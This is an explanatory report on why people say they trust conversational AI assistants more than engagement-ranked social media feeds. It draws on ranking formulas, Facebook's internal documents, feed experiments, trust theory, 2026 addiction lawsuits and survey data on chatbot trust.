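# Why people trust conversational AI more than social media feeds, and whether that trust will last

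## What are a feed, an assistant and trust?

A social media feed is a stream of posts that a platform chooses and orders for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click on, watch or reply to. An assistant, or chatbot, is a general-purpose AI system that people use through conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Many people have come to distrust the feeds they open every day, while many who use assistants say they trust them. But the companies behind assistants also need growth and revenue, and Google runs both Gemini and YouTube. Whether the difference in trust is real and can last depends partly on how the two products work and partly on what people mean by "trust".

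### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has far more posts than any user will look at, so its software first picks out a few hundred candidates with a fast, rough filter. It then scores each candidate for that particular user and puts the highest scores at the top. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by Arvind Narayanan of the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that the score is essentially a prediction based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Most of the information for that prediction comes from past behavior. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, by Narayanan's rough estimate, and by then the person's age or gender adds little to the prediction.

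Engagement broadly means measured use, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. A social media company ultimately wants advertising revenue and users who keep coming back, but nobody has a good way to measure how a single post affects either. So to rank posts, the platform uses engagement it can measure immediately, such as likes, comments or minutes watched, as a proxy for those goals.

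On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the score is mainly a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

A machine-learned model estimates the probabilities. People at the company set the weights, as Facebook's engineers did by hand for likes, comments and other reactions.

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30 (both numbers are invented). If a user has a 20% chance of liking a calm post and a 1% chance of commenting on it, the post scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50. A provoking post with a 5% chance of each scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.55, so it ranks first even though the user is four times as likely to like the calm one. The comment weight is enough to produce this order, without any rule written to favor provocation. The provoking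 post ranks first at any comment weight above 3.75.

Formulas can also subtract points for predicted negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested". Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, and Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that this prediction counted heavily. Suppose the user in the example has a 2% chance of rejecting the provoking post, and a rejection is weighted at −60. The post's score falls by 1.20 to 0.35, which puts it below the calm post.

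The basic design has not changed much since. According to X's description of its 2026 code, a model based on Grok, the company's language model, predicts how likely each kind of engagement is, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. That August, X released the weights it uses. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like.

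None of this requires very good predictions. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks ranking is powerful in the aggregate because, across millions of people, it reliably finds the posts that many of them will react to.

### How an assistant is made

A feed selects from what other people wrote, while an assistant writes its own answers. An assistant's developer starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how each passage continues. The resulting base model is fluent but not yet very useful in conversation, since it may well continue a question with more questions.

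Two more stages turn the model into an assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them for ChatGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the company's system rates each one using scores called reward signals. An update then makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely and the lower-rated kinds less likely. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The last of these can come directly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

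The developer of an assistant also chooses weights. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape how the model behaves at the end of training. A feed computes a score for every candidate post each time a user opens the app, whereas an assistant's scores are used in training, before the conversation starts. The user sees only their effect on the assistant's behavior.

### What measured use leaves out

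Companies that run feeds and companies that run assistants test changes in much the same way. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what the groups do. Because the groups are chosen at random, the company can attribute a clear difference in behavior to the change. One common measure is retention, the share of users who come back within a set period. If 1,000 people first open an app on Monday and 400 of them open it again on Tuesday, its one-day retention is 40%. Feed companies tune for session length, engagement and daily return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. When OpenAI tests new ChatGPT models, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer side by side, and usage patterns.

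All of these record what people do. Treating them as a record of what people want assumes that choices reveal preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this assumption fails online even when the platform means well. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest absent-mindedly finish a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

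Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and with probability *p* it moves on to the next one without any decision being involved. When it does not, a reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*; once it has had enough, further items bring it nothing and cost it time. The user therefore sees on average 1/(1 − *q*) items worth having, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) more out of momentum. With invented values of 2 for each worthwhile item and a time cost of 1 for every item, the averages come out like this:

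| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic pull | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | +10 |
| Some pull | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | +9 |
| Strong pull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | +1 |
| Stronger still | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | −9 |
| No pull, more worth seeing | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | +20 |

A session of 19 items and a session of 20 look almost the same in an A/B test, but the user gains twenty times as much from the 20-item session. In the "stronger still" row, the user's reflective self, which also decides whether to open the app, foresees the loss and stays away, so the 29-item session never happens. Engagement climbs with each change to the content, from 10 items to 11 to 19, and then this user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

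Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, though someone could reasonably argue that idle pleasure counts too. They don't consider all impulsively appealing content harmful. Some of it is good for users, and a platform should keep offering it. They object that a platform can't use session length to distinguish this content from the harmful kind.

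There is direct evidence of this gap. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that surveyed 715 randomly selected X users about their personal values, then compared posts from the accounts each person followed with the algorithm's "For You" selection. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that fitted them. People engage more with what they disagree with, and the ranking system cannot tell an angry reply from an interested one. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), experiments with 141 and 250 people let users set weights on values instead of actions, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. But values stated in a survey are only a rough guide to what people would endorse on reflection. Someone may disagree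 with a post and still be glad to have read it, and Ziv Epstein, first author of the study of X users, warns that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes.

### What it means to trust something

Trust here means willingness to depend on something whose conduct one cannot fully check. This is close to the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which concerns managers and employees but is now used well beyond that setting. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman stress that trust involves making oneself vulnerable, so predictability alone is not enough. Employees can predict the reaction of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news, but that doesn't make them willing to bring it.

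In this model, people decide whether to trust someone by judging their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a person can be trusted with one task and not another. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the person finds acceptable. A company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would be keeping to a principle, but few customers would consider that integrity. Each of the three can be present without the others. An employee might think a senior colleague brilliant and honest but still not confess a mistake, because the colleague has shown no sign of caring what happens to the employee.

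Feeds fit this scheme awkwardly. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is benevolent but lacks the ability to tell what its users want. Users who feel worse after an hour of scrolling cannot see that the problem is ability, so the platform looks to them as if it does not care.

It may also be impossible to trust software in this sense. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to trust in a party that the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. In their view, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See drop this condition in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. They allow the agent to be a machine, arguing that people respond to technology socially and that trust measurably affects whether they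 use it. Research on assistants needs this looser definition, but it makes benevolence ambiguous, because a user may be attributing good intentions to the company or to the program.

Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on what a system says or does. Each can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a person may distrust a feed but open it many times a day because neighbors post their news there. Usage figures therefore cannot show that people trust a product, and survey answers about trust cannot show that they act on its advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and its maker, and does not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

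Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in reliability. Imagine an assistant that gets 95% of questions about grammar right and 60% of questions about local tenancy law. A user who trusts it about equally on both may be right on average, but will still rely too heavily on its answers about a lease. More trust in an assistant or a feed is therefore not in itself an improvement.

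Someone can trust a tool to do its job, trust the company that makes it to behave decently, or trust the content that comes out of it, without trusting the other two. A user of a feed may believe a cousin's post about a flooded road, think the ranking that buried it for two days is useless, and consider the company that runs the platform greedy. With an assistant, trusting the tool and trusting the content are nearly the same, because the model writes the answer. Trust in the company is still separate, since plenty of people could take a chatbot's advice on a recipe and not want its maker to keep their medical questions. A person who says "I don't trust social media" may mean the strangers who post there, and one who says "I trust ChatGPT" may mean only that its answers have mostly been right.

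## How did engagement-ranked feeds lose trust?

Distrust of feeds came years after their mass adoption. Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, and hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups because it showed their everyday activity to all their friends. But they kept using it, and by 2011 half of American adults used at least one social media site, according to the Pew Research Center. That year journalists credited Facebook and Twitter with helping protesters organize in Tunisia and Egypt. As late as 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% saw a negative one. By 2019, 50% saw a positive effect and 33% a negative one.

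"Technology companies" includes firms that sell phones and cloud storage, so these numbers are only a rough measure of opinion about feeds. When Pew asked about social media specifically in 2020, 64% of Americans said it had a mostly negative effect on the country and 10% said mostly positive. Goodwill seems to have lasted at least four years after mass adoption, then fallen sharply over the next four.

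### From newest first to ranked

Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Facebook made popularity the default order in 2009, and Twitter and Instagram introduced ranked feeds in 2016. Facebook's users had been using a ranked feed for about six years when Pew found so much goodwill in 2015. Ranking did not put people off at once, though it may have slowly damaged their trust during that time.

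The companies had good commercial reasons to rank their feeds. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal presentation from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?", in which a Facebook employee wrote that use drops immediately wherever the company switches ranking off. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020, and the company warned investors for years in its financial filings that falling engagement could seriously harm the business.

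The same employee thought ranking had changed what a Facebook friend was. In a chronological feed, dull acquaintances' posts take up space, which gives people a reason to decline their friend requests. A good ranking algorithm hides those posts, so people have little reason to decline and accept requests from anyone who might someday share something interesting. The employee argued that this discouraged personal sharing and let bad content spread further, but colleagues disagreed in the comments.

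### Facebook's 2018 change

By 2017 Facebook's staff were worried because comments, likes and reshares were falling, and personal posts had been declining for longer. In January 2018 the head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that ranking would favor posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that the change was also motivated by fear that users might eventually leave altogether.

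Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions". Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN reported on. These were the points for each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

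That fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals did poorly. If Facebook counted all the comments as significant, they earned the post 480,000 points before multipliers, the same number as 480,000 likes would.

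Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, show that Facebook's staff understood much of this at the time. They surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Data scientists wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019, company researchers reported that the new algorithm had led one Polish party's social media team to increase its share of negative posts from about half to 80%. But the change worked for the business. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

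One part of Facebook's ranking formula boosted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to her memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. In Hagey and Horwitz's account, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

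The tradeoff wasn't always real. Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and a staff member asked early on whether this would favor controversial posts. The company later found that it did. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that in 2019 data scientists linked posts that drew angry reactions to misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company dropped a proposal to lower the emoji weight that year and cut it to 1.5 likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. When Facebook set the weight of anger to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized press coverage of the story, pointing out that Facebook had not singled out anger, since "love" and "sad" had also counted as five likes.

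Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post classified as bad to demote it. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### What the public was reacting to

Hardly anyone outside Facebook knew these weights before 2021, and by then trust had already fallen. Users could notice that their feeds were angrier without knowing why, but they were also reading a lot of bad news about the company. From 2017, Facebook faced criticism over Russian use of the platform to interfere in the 2016 US election. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz.

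The Ponemon Institute, which researches privacy, had been asking Facebook users whether they thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information. In 2017, 79% agreed, but a week after the Cambridge Analytica reports, only 27% did. The question was about privacy, and such a sudden drop can hardly be due to a ranking change that Facebook had begun to roll out two months earlier. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the reports damaged belief in the company's integrity and benevolence, while its ability to show people interesting posts had not changed.

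Facebook's new algorithm also drew political complaints, and senior Republicans met the company's executives about it in June 2018. Brad Parscale, who had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, later called "healthy" a "cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He thought the change suppressed his side, while BuzzFeed's chief executive thought it rewarded outrage. Both distrusted the people who set the algorithm's weights, and choosing different weights would not easily have fixed that.

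People went on using the product all the same, and by 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users.

### What ranking does in experiments

Because ranking, scandal and politics all arrived together, surveys can't separate their effects. Experiments can at least isolate the ranking.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen under each system. Users then rated the tweets, in random order and without labels, on the emotions they expressed, the feelings they caused and whether the user wanted to see more like them. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and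 0.5 is moderate.

Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt worse about that side afterward, by 0.17 SD. They rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. This fits the history fairly well, since a user can get value from a ranked feed and still think that it keeps showing them political fights.

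Milli and colleagues also reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to reorder, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

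It is much less certain that any of this has a lasting effect on people's attitudes. Meta, Facebook's parent company, let academics test changes to real feeds around the 2020 US election, and Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two of the experiments. In one, with 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some participants got chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, and their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not detectably change. The other experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Attitudes again did not detectably change, but users knew less about the news, because more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Meta could veto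 a research question only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

One explanation for the null result is that turning off a feed's ranking doesn't undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from chronological to ranked used X more, and their views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing after it is turned off. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological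 feed, and they may have been unusual, since most X users used the ranked one.

Changing what the ranking favors has affected hostility more than turning the ranking off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; experiment published in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week with those posts ranked lower, users felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment that ranked such posts higher, users felt 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change measurably affected how much people used X.

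*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, also found a small effect. It ran five alternative rankings for six months on the desktop Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how users felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed need not drive users away. On average, though, users reported slightly worse experiences. Most of that decline came from the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes, perhaps because they displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

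These experiments mainly measured attitudes toward parties and policies rather than toward the platform, so we can't tell from them how much of the lost trust is due to ranking. They make it plausible that ranking gave people more to be angry about, but the small effects on political attitudes are a reason to doubt the more sweeping claims about ranking's effects.

### Regulation and the 2026 trials

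Governments acted well after public opinion had turned. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy. Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of their feeds that does not profile the user. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, that option will do little for people who have already followed the accounts the algorithm suggested. In December 2025 Australia began barring children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms.

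In the United States, plaintiffs have sued the companies, accusing them of deliberately designing their products to be addictive. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A verdict against Meta in New Mexico had come the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the Los Angeles award at $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

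Far more money is at stake in a case against Meta that 29 state attorneys general took to trial in California in August. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites projections of more than $1 trillion in damages claims. Meta is worth about $1.5 trillion. Individuals and public bodies have filed thousands of other suits, but by late October only two cases with individual plaintiffs had reached trial or were about to, according to *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (Reuters, 2026). Meta avoided the second trial by settling with both plaintiffs, reaching the later settlement at the end of October, according to *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (CBS News, 2026). Snap, which makes Snapchat, remained a defendant.

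The verdict is weak evidence about feeds in general because it concerns harm to one young woman, and it is on appeal. The trials also can't have caused the loss of trust that surveys had recorded by 2020. But they matter to anyone building an assistant, because the plaintiffs are challenging the design of social media products as well as the posts on them.

### Which causes an assistant lacks

A useful test of each suspected cause is whether a chronological feed would have removed it. If not, ranking cannot be the whole explanation.

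| Cause of distrust | Would a chronological feed remove it? | Does an assistant lack it by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement | Yes | Yes, in a conversation, though training can reward answers that users like |
| Misinformation from other users | No | Partly. Nobody else posts into the chat, but the model can repeat false web pages and make its own mistakes |
| Hostile content | Only some of it | Mostly. There are no strangers attacking each other |
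| Privacy scandals | No | No |
| Political suspicion of the company | No | No |

An assistant's clearest advantage over a feed is that it has no crowd to please. A party's media team can't fill a private conversation with attacks to attract comments, and publishers don't have to choose between making bad content and losing their audience. But the sharpest fall in trust recorded here followed a privacy scandal, and assistants have no built-in protection against one. People tell them about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often in more detail than they would share in a post.

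## Do people trust chatbots more than feeds?

People who get health information from chatbots rate it more highly than people who get health information from social media rate theirs. The difference mostly disappears among the public as a whole, and some of the numbers used to claim a large gap don't measure trust in either source.

Several surveys since late 2024 allow a comparison. Search Engine Journal's *Public Trust In AI Surpasses Social Media, Rutgers Study Finds* covers one by Rutgers University, and Government Technology covers one by the communications firm Proof Strategies. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents two measures from the polling company Morning Consult. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) published *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026).

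| Survey | Sample and date | What it measured | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, in Search Engine Journal | 4,767 US adults, October–November 2024 | Trust it to benefit the public | 47% | 39% |
| Proof Strategies, in Government Technology | 1,501 US adults, November 2025 | Trust it for reliable information | 37% (AI searches) | 41% (YouTube, the highest platform) |
| Morning Consult poll, in Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | Trust it to use AI responsibly (yes minus no) | −14 (AI companies) | −23 (platforms) |
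| Morning Consult brand tracking, in Laughlin | US adults, to April 2026 | Average distrust of brands, among people who know them | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| ACSI | 2,711 US adults, April 2026 | Customer satisfaction, 0 to 100 | 73 | 74 |

The Rutgers result is the most favorable to AI, but the question was about AI in general. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share thinking of chatbots may well have been smaller in 2024, since only about seven in ten Americans had heard of them.

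Morning Consult's scores of −14 and −23 measure whether people trust each industry to use AI responsibly, not how much they trust it overall. A social media company could therefore score badly because people dislike fake videos in their feeds, whatever they think of the feeds otherwise. Morning Consult's brand tracking asks a more general question, whether people trust a brand to do the right thing, and on that question AI's nine-point lead disappears. Of the 198 brand categories tracked, AI has the tenth-highest distrust and social media the eleventh.

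ACSI's index measures satisfaction, not trust. A person can be satisfied with a feed that passes the time and still not believe much of what is in it. News coverage has confused the two. Pendlebury called Gemini "the most trusted AI platform" because it had the highest satisfaction score. In the same story, social media's overall score is 74. The 78 that people sometimes compare with AI's 73 is the score for YouTube alone.

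Few people trust chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, only 20% of people across dozens of countries trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. In the Proof Strategies survey, YouTube scored slightly higher than AI searches for reliable information, but it was the most trusted platform, so its score doesn't represent social media as a whole. People who trust a news video on YouTube may be trusting the broadcaster that posted it, and a chatbot's answer gains less credibility this way. News is also a minor use of chatbots. In Pew's February survey, about four in ten Americans used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. Someone could therefore find a chatbot excellent at fixing spreadsheets and still have good reason to doubt its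 account of this morning's election results.

Question wording also makes a large difference. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of Americans trusted AI-generated news, more than twice the Reuters Institute's international figure. Yet The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* shows that the United States is one of the less trusting countries in the institute's data. The surveys were more than a year apart, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Differences between questions seem to affect the results by more than any gap between AI and social media, so comparisons within a survey are much more useful than comparisons between surveys.

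### Users and nonusers

The Reuters Institute's 20% is an average of two very different groups. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 44% of users trust the news they get from them. Among nonusers the figure is 17%. The average works out as

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 4.4% + 15.3% = 19.7%

People who don't get news from a chatbot account for more than three quarters of that total, so the figure mostly reflects their opinions.

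The chapter gives no figures for trust in news on social media, so the same calculation isn't possible for feeds. But even if the public trusts two sources equally, one source's users may trust it more than the other's users do. Suppose 20% of the public trusted news on social media too, and half the public got news there. At most 40% of those users could then trust it, and only if no nonusers did. If 10% of nonusers trusted it, the figure for users would be 30%. Chatbots, at 44%, would be ahead among people who use each source for news, but only under these assumptions.

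There is firmer evidence on health. For Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 5,111 US adults answered the same questions about both sources in October 2025, and only people who used a source rated it:

| | Chatbots | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who get health information there at least sometimes | 22% | 36% |
| Users who call it highly accurate | 18% | 7% |
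| Users who call it not too or not at all accurate | 23% | 47% |
| Frequent users who call it highly accurate | 45% | 24% |
| Less frequent users who call it highly accurate | 13% | 3% |

Chatbots do better than feeds on every rating, but much of their advantage is that fewer people think badly of them. Most users rate chatbots in the middle. By comparison, 65% of people who get health information from doctors and other providers call it highly accurate, and 48% say so of major health websites.

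The two groups of users overlap a good deal, which makes the comparison fairer, since 61% of those who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes also get it from social media. The mix of frequent and occasional users doesn't explain the gap either. The averages in the table imply that frequent users are roughly a sixth of the chatbot group and a fifth of the social media group, which if anything should help social media. But judging a source accurate is only a judgment of its ability, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense. A user who thinks a chatbot's medical answers are accurate may still suspect that its maker will sell the user's questions.

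### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Users' high trust could be a result of using chatbots or a reason for using them. Imagine 1,000 people who match the Reuters Institute's averages:

| | Trust chatbot news | Don't express trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Of the 197 people who trust chatbot news, 44 (22%) use it, compared with 56 (7%) of the 803 who don't express trust. People who trust it are therefore about three times as likely to use it. Use is also higher in countries where more people trust chatbot news. According to The Decoder, differences in trust statistically account for 81% of the variation in use between countries (R² = 0.81). The relationship is much weaker for social media.

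The Reuters Institute attributes this to how people come across news. Asking a chatbot about the news is still new and takes a deliberate choice, so people who distrust the answers mostly don't ask. On social media, people see news while looking at something else, whether or not they trust it. If this is right, the average for chatbot users leaves out most of the people who distrust chatbots, while the average for social media users is lowered by people who distrust feeds but still use them. Chatbots would then get higher trust ratings from their users even if the public as a whole trusted both equally.

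The correlations alone can't establish that trust led people to use chatbots. The table would look the same if 100 people had started using chatbots at random and good experiences had then raised trust among them from 17% to 44%. The weaker correlation for social media doesn't settle the question either, because using a feed may not make people trust it more.

Nonusers' own reasons are better evidence. In Pew's February survey, six in ten people who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. So distrust keeps some people away, but indifference keeps away more. Laughlin reports that people who don't use AI are roughly 20 points more likely to answer "don't know" or "no opinion" about any given AI brand, so many of the 83% of nonusers who don't express trust in chatbot news may just have no view of it.

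Selection probably continues after people start using chatbots. The frequent users in Pew's health survey presumably include many who tried a chatbot, liked the answers and came back, while disappointed users became occasional users or stopped. ACSI found that paying subscribers gave ChatGPT a satisfaction score of 80, compared with 73 among its users overall. Subscribers may get a better product, but dissatisfied users would also have been less likely to start or keep paying.

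All this matters for whether the trust will last. Suppose the share of people using chatbots for news rises from 10% to 30%, the newcomers are typical nonusers, and using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. Trust among users would then be

(10 × 44% + 20 × 17%) / 30 = 26%

Trust among users would have fallen by 18 points even if no individual had come to trust chatbots less, and that fall could easily be mistaken for a backlash.

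This can't explain the recent decline in trust in the United States, because the decline shows up among all adults. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the share of Americans who say they use chatbots grew from 31% to 49%, according to Laughlin. But average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) fell from a peak of 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. The share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Laughlin notes that the drop in trust coincided with news of layoffs attributed to AI, privacy and mental health incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes.

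Young Americans already use chatbots much as people use feeds, often and without much trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but are also more likely to expect it to harm society. In Morning Consult's tracking, Gen Z's net trust in AI brands is 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials. Early on, whether people tried chatbots may have depended on trust, but they don't seem to need trust to keep using them once a school or workplace assumes they will.

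### The tool and its maker

The most widely quoted evidence of trust in chatbots comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that runs regular international surveys and online discussions about AI. *How the World Lives with AI*, CIP's summary of its 2025 results, reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies. CIP compared chatbots with doctors, elected officials, faith leaders and corporations, but not with feeds, so these numbers can't show that people trust chatbots more than feeds. They do suggest that many people distinguish between a chatbot and the company behind it.

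Part of the 21-point gap may come from the wording of the questions. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants rated how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and companies "to do what is right". Someone could think that a chatbot serves them well and that the company behind it wrongs the writers whose books it used for training. That person would answer the two questions differently without distinguishing between the chatbot's good intentions and the company's.

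The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) best-known figure, 58%, is the share of people who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports it from a round with 1,052 participants, in which 28% said the same of elected officials. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the 58% as people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but CIP's data don't support that. At least 30% trusted their chatbot but not officials, and that share could reach 58% only if nobody trusted both. CIP also asked a question closer to a direct comparison, whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than government representatives, and 38% agreed.

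Trust in chatbots may also have been higher than usual in that round. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds from March to August 2025, puts it at 50%.

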